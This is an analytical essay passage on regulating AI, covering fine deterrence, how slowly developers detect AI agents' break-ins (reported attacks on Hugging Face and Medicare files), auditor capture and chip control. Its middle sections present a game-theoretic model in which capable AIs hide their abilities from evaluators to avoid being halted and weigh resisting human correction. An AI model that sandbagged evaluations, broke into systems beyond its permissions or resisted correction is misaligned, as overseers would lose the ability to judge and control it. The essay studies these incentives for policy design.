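All six companies that signed the accord are American, so the Commission can fine them without hurting a European employer of the same size. But Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase the tension. The Commission faces the same choice as the people in Thompson's first game. If a break-in cost Europeans €60 million and a fine would provoke tariffs that cost them €500 million, the Commission would have a reason not to fine the company, unless it expected leniency to lead to something much worse.

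### What a fine of 3 percent deters

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, a 3 percent fine is $1.2 billion. If the developer sees a 25 percent chance of being fined, the expected penalty is $300 million, so the fine deters only violations that would gain it less than that. The developer's revenue is about $3.3 billion a month. If skipping a safety test raised one month's revenue by a tenth, the developer would gain about $330 million, which is more than the expected penalty.

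The 25 percent has to cover both the chance of detecting the violation and the chance of winning in court. The Commission might have a 50 percent chance of each, for example. The lawyers' doubts about models in testing therefore make the fine deter less, just as poor inspection would. If the courts settled that question in the Commission's favour and the Commission became certain to win, the fine would deter gains of up to $600 million.

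Fast growth makes the fine less of a deterrent, because the AI Act bases fines on the previous year's revenue. If the developer expects $120 billion in revenue next year, a $1.2 billion fine is only 1 percent of what it stands to earn.

Losing the European market would cost the developer more. If a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU, a year's exclusion would mean $8 billion in lost sales, or $2 billion on average at the same 25 percent chance. But European companies that use the model would lose access to it and would press the Commission to give way, so the developer may not believe the threat.

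Private lawsuits could add to the penalty. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs argue that the company is liable even if its agents acted on their own. Unlike a fine tied to revenue, damages can grow with the harm, but they are still limited by what the company can pay before it goes bankrupt.

### Finding out what an agent has done

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government that relies on the developer to tell it about a case like this has to wait for the company to notice what its agent did, and then for the company to report it. A law can shorten the second wait by setting a reporting deadline, such as 15 days, but the government will still wait three months if the developer takes that long to discover the breach.

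The first wait can be long even for companies that are trying to find out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company established on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which happened in tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu news agency. Hugging Face knows a lot about computer security, and a victim that knew less might not have noticed the attack.

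Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting what they find. Suppose a developer that reports a breach pays $200 million, and one that conceals it pays $1.2 billion if someone else uncovers it. Reporting costs the developer less on average only if the chance of exposure is above about 17 percent. A lower fine for prompt reporting would encourage disclosure, but it would also give the developer less reason to prevent the breach.

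Outside evaluators might notice abuse sooner, since they would not have to wait for a report, but they would still have to understand what they were looking at. In defending self-policing, Trump said that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into models this complex, and he has a point about the difficulty. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators had to rely on one of the models involved. If inspectors need AI to detect abuse, human regulation depends partly on whether AIs will report one another.

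### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

Regulators could try to act before any harm, by halting an AI once tests show that it has become too capable. But Mohseni proved that in his model, a rule based on capability alone rewards concealment. Let V be what an AI gains by continuing to run, and η (eta) the probability that evaluators catch it hiding its abilities. If humans halt every AI they know to be highly capable, such an AI gains nothing by being open. It hides if the cost of hiding is less than

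(1 − η)V.

If V is 100 and the hiding cost is 20, the AI hides unless evaluators would catch it more than 80 percent of the time. This holds as long as highly capable AIs are not too common.

Aligned AIs also hide their capabilities, because they too lose by being halted. An AI that scores low may therefore still be capable, and catching it hiding does not show that it is misaligned. The theoretical model assumes that the AI values continuing and understands the rule. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately do badly on capability tests when people set them up to do so, though this is weaker evidence than if the models had chosen to on their own. Developers also have a reason to keep scores low if a high score brings expensive duties.

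Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to halt an AI based only on its capability. Suppose hiding its abilities lowers an AI's payoff by 10 and evaluators catch half of the AIs that hide, so hiding is worth 40 on average when V is 100. Now suppose regulators let a highly capable AI continue if it also passes a test of its goals, which 70 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones would pass. Being open is worth 70 on average to an aligned AI, so it reveals its abilities. It is worth only 10 to a misaligned AI, which therefore hides, and hiding becomes evidence of misalignment. This result depends on the quality of the test. If misaligned AIs passed half the time, being open would be worth 50 to them, and they would have no reason to hide.

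Regulators can also measure how much computing a developer uses to train a model, which the AI has no control over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes this the trigger for closer inspection and discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An auditor could look for undeclared training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor can detect the delay without seeing what the chip is computing. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, though, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

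Better oversight also gives an AI more reason to resist it, because correction becomes more likely. Mohseni considers an AI that has limited goals and could dictate terms to humans, who value both their consumption and their ability to correct the AI. If humans give the two equal weight, and the AI would achieve its goal completely without human control, it will accept full control with a 10 percent chance of correction only if it puts a weight of at least 0.17 on human welfare. If the chance of correction is 50 percent, the weight has to be at least 0.5.

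### Who chooses the auditor

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, which makes it a form of collusion. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and bring 300 million people a benefit of one dollar each. The rule is worth having, but each company will pay lobbyists to fight it, while hardly anyone will write a letter over a dollar. Stigler thought that industries therefore usually get the regulation they want, including rules that keep out competitors. His evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways were more vulnerable to competition from trucks, and looser where many farmers used trucks.

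His theory does not easily explain why Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although many of the established companies wanted to keep the rules that protected them. A regulator can also be lenient without having been captured. Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues studied American banks whose federal and state supervisors took turns examining them on a fixed schedule. They reported in 2014 that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors seemed to worry more about the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that these supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks.

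The best evidence about auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

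Companies under the White House accord will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Illinois has adopted an AI audit law, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. A legal duty can stop a company from skipping its audit, and a registry can help a state exclude bad auditors, but auditors may still be lenient with a client who can replace them. A government could instead charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Even then, audits would be harder to recheck than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney, because there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI is safe.

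American policy in 2026 shows some of what Stigler would have predicted. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. According to one consultant's account in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. In August, smaller AI companies complained that the government was keeping its rulebook for advanced models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The companies that signed the accord will also meet to set safety standards together. Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

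A government could prefer 30 days because it thinks delay is dangerous, and secrecy about how it tests for weapons risks may be sensible, so this does not prove capture. But if the companies write the standards and hire the auditors, the public has no way to tell whether those are the real reasons or pretexts.

### Who holds the chips

Controlling computer chips could give regulators more power than fines do. Belfield proposes that governments let developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Regulators could withhold chips before any harm occurred, and this would constrain the AI as well as the company, because an AI cannot run without chips. He would also bar countries without certified regulation from importing the chips. The supply is unusually easy to control because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide,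 whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield warns that his plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train advanced models on chips scattered across many small sites.

The leverage would belong to whoever controls the chips, but Mohseni shows why competition among suppliers would destroy it. Suppose an AI would give up as much as 100 for a supply of chips, and any of ten countries could provide them and would accept as little as 5. The countries would undercut one another until they were offering the chips for about 5. One country that controlled the whole supply, or ten that bargained together, could ask for nearly 100.

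That country could then keep everything it was paid. Suppose a hundred people each had 10 before AI. With AI, the one who controls the chips has 600 and the other 99 have 5 each. The average has risen from 10 to almost 11, but 99 people are worse off. In an example Mohseni computed, a small group in this position stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs anyone, even if the AI does not care about people at all. In the same example, everyone else becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI cares about them.

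Like Edward I, protectors who held the chips would have something the strong party wanted but no certain reason to use it for the weak party. Voters can replace a government that misuses its control of chips, and a treaty can spread that control among several countries. But those countries would have to keep bargaining as a group, or the AI could buy chips from whichever one agreed to a separate deal.

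### What imperfect protectors can still do

Regulators can be useful now even if they could not restrain a superintelligence. Suppose humans have a 10 percent chance each year of permanently losing control of AI, and mediocre regulation lowers it to 6 percent. The chance of still being in control after five years rises from 59 to 73 percent. Even Mohseni thinks human leverage can gain time. He would use it to work on ways to check whether an AI is aligned, hold it to its promises, and build AIs whose goals limited resources can satisfy.

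Humans can also set terms while they are the stronger side. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Auditors who start work in 2027 would at least have some practice and some records to compare before a government gave them legal powers. Developers have agreed to inspections while they can still refuse them, and the same access may be harder to get from a company or an AI that has become much more powerful.

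Weak regulation can make things worse if people trust it too much. If regulation cut each AI system's chance of causing a disaster by a third, but official approval led companies and governments to use twice as many systems, the expected number of disasters would rise by a third. Peace talks can encourage arming in a similar way.

Mohseni would have regulators track how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is. They could start by estimating how long data centres, power stations and chip factories would keep running without their human staff. An AI could not lower that time by deliberately doing badly on a test. A government could set a legal limit on it while developers still need human workers and the government's permission to build.
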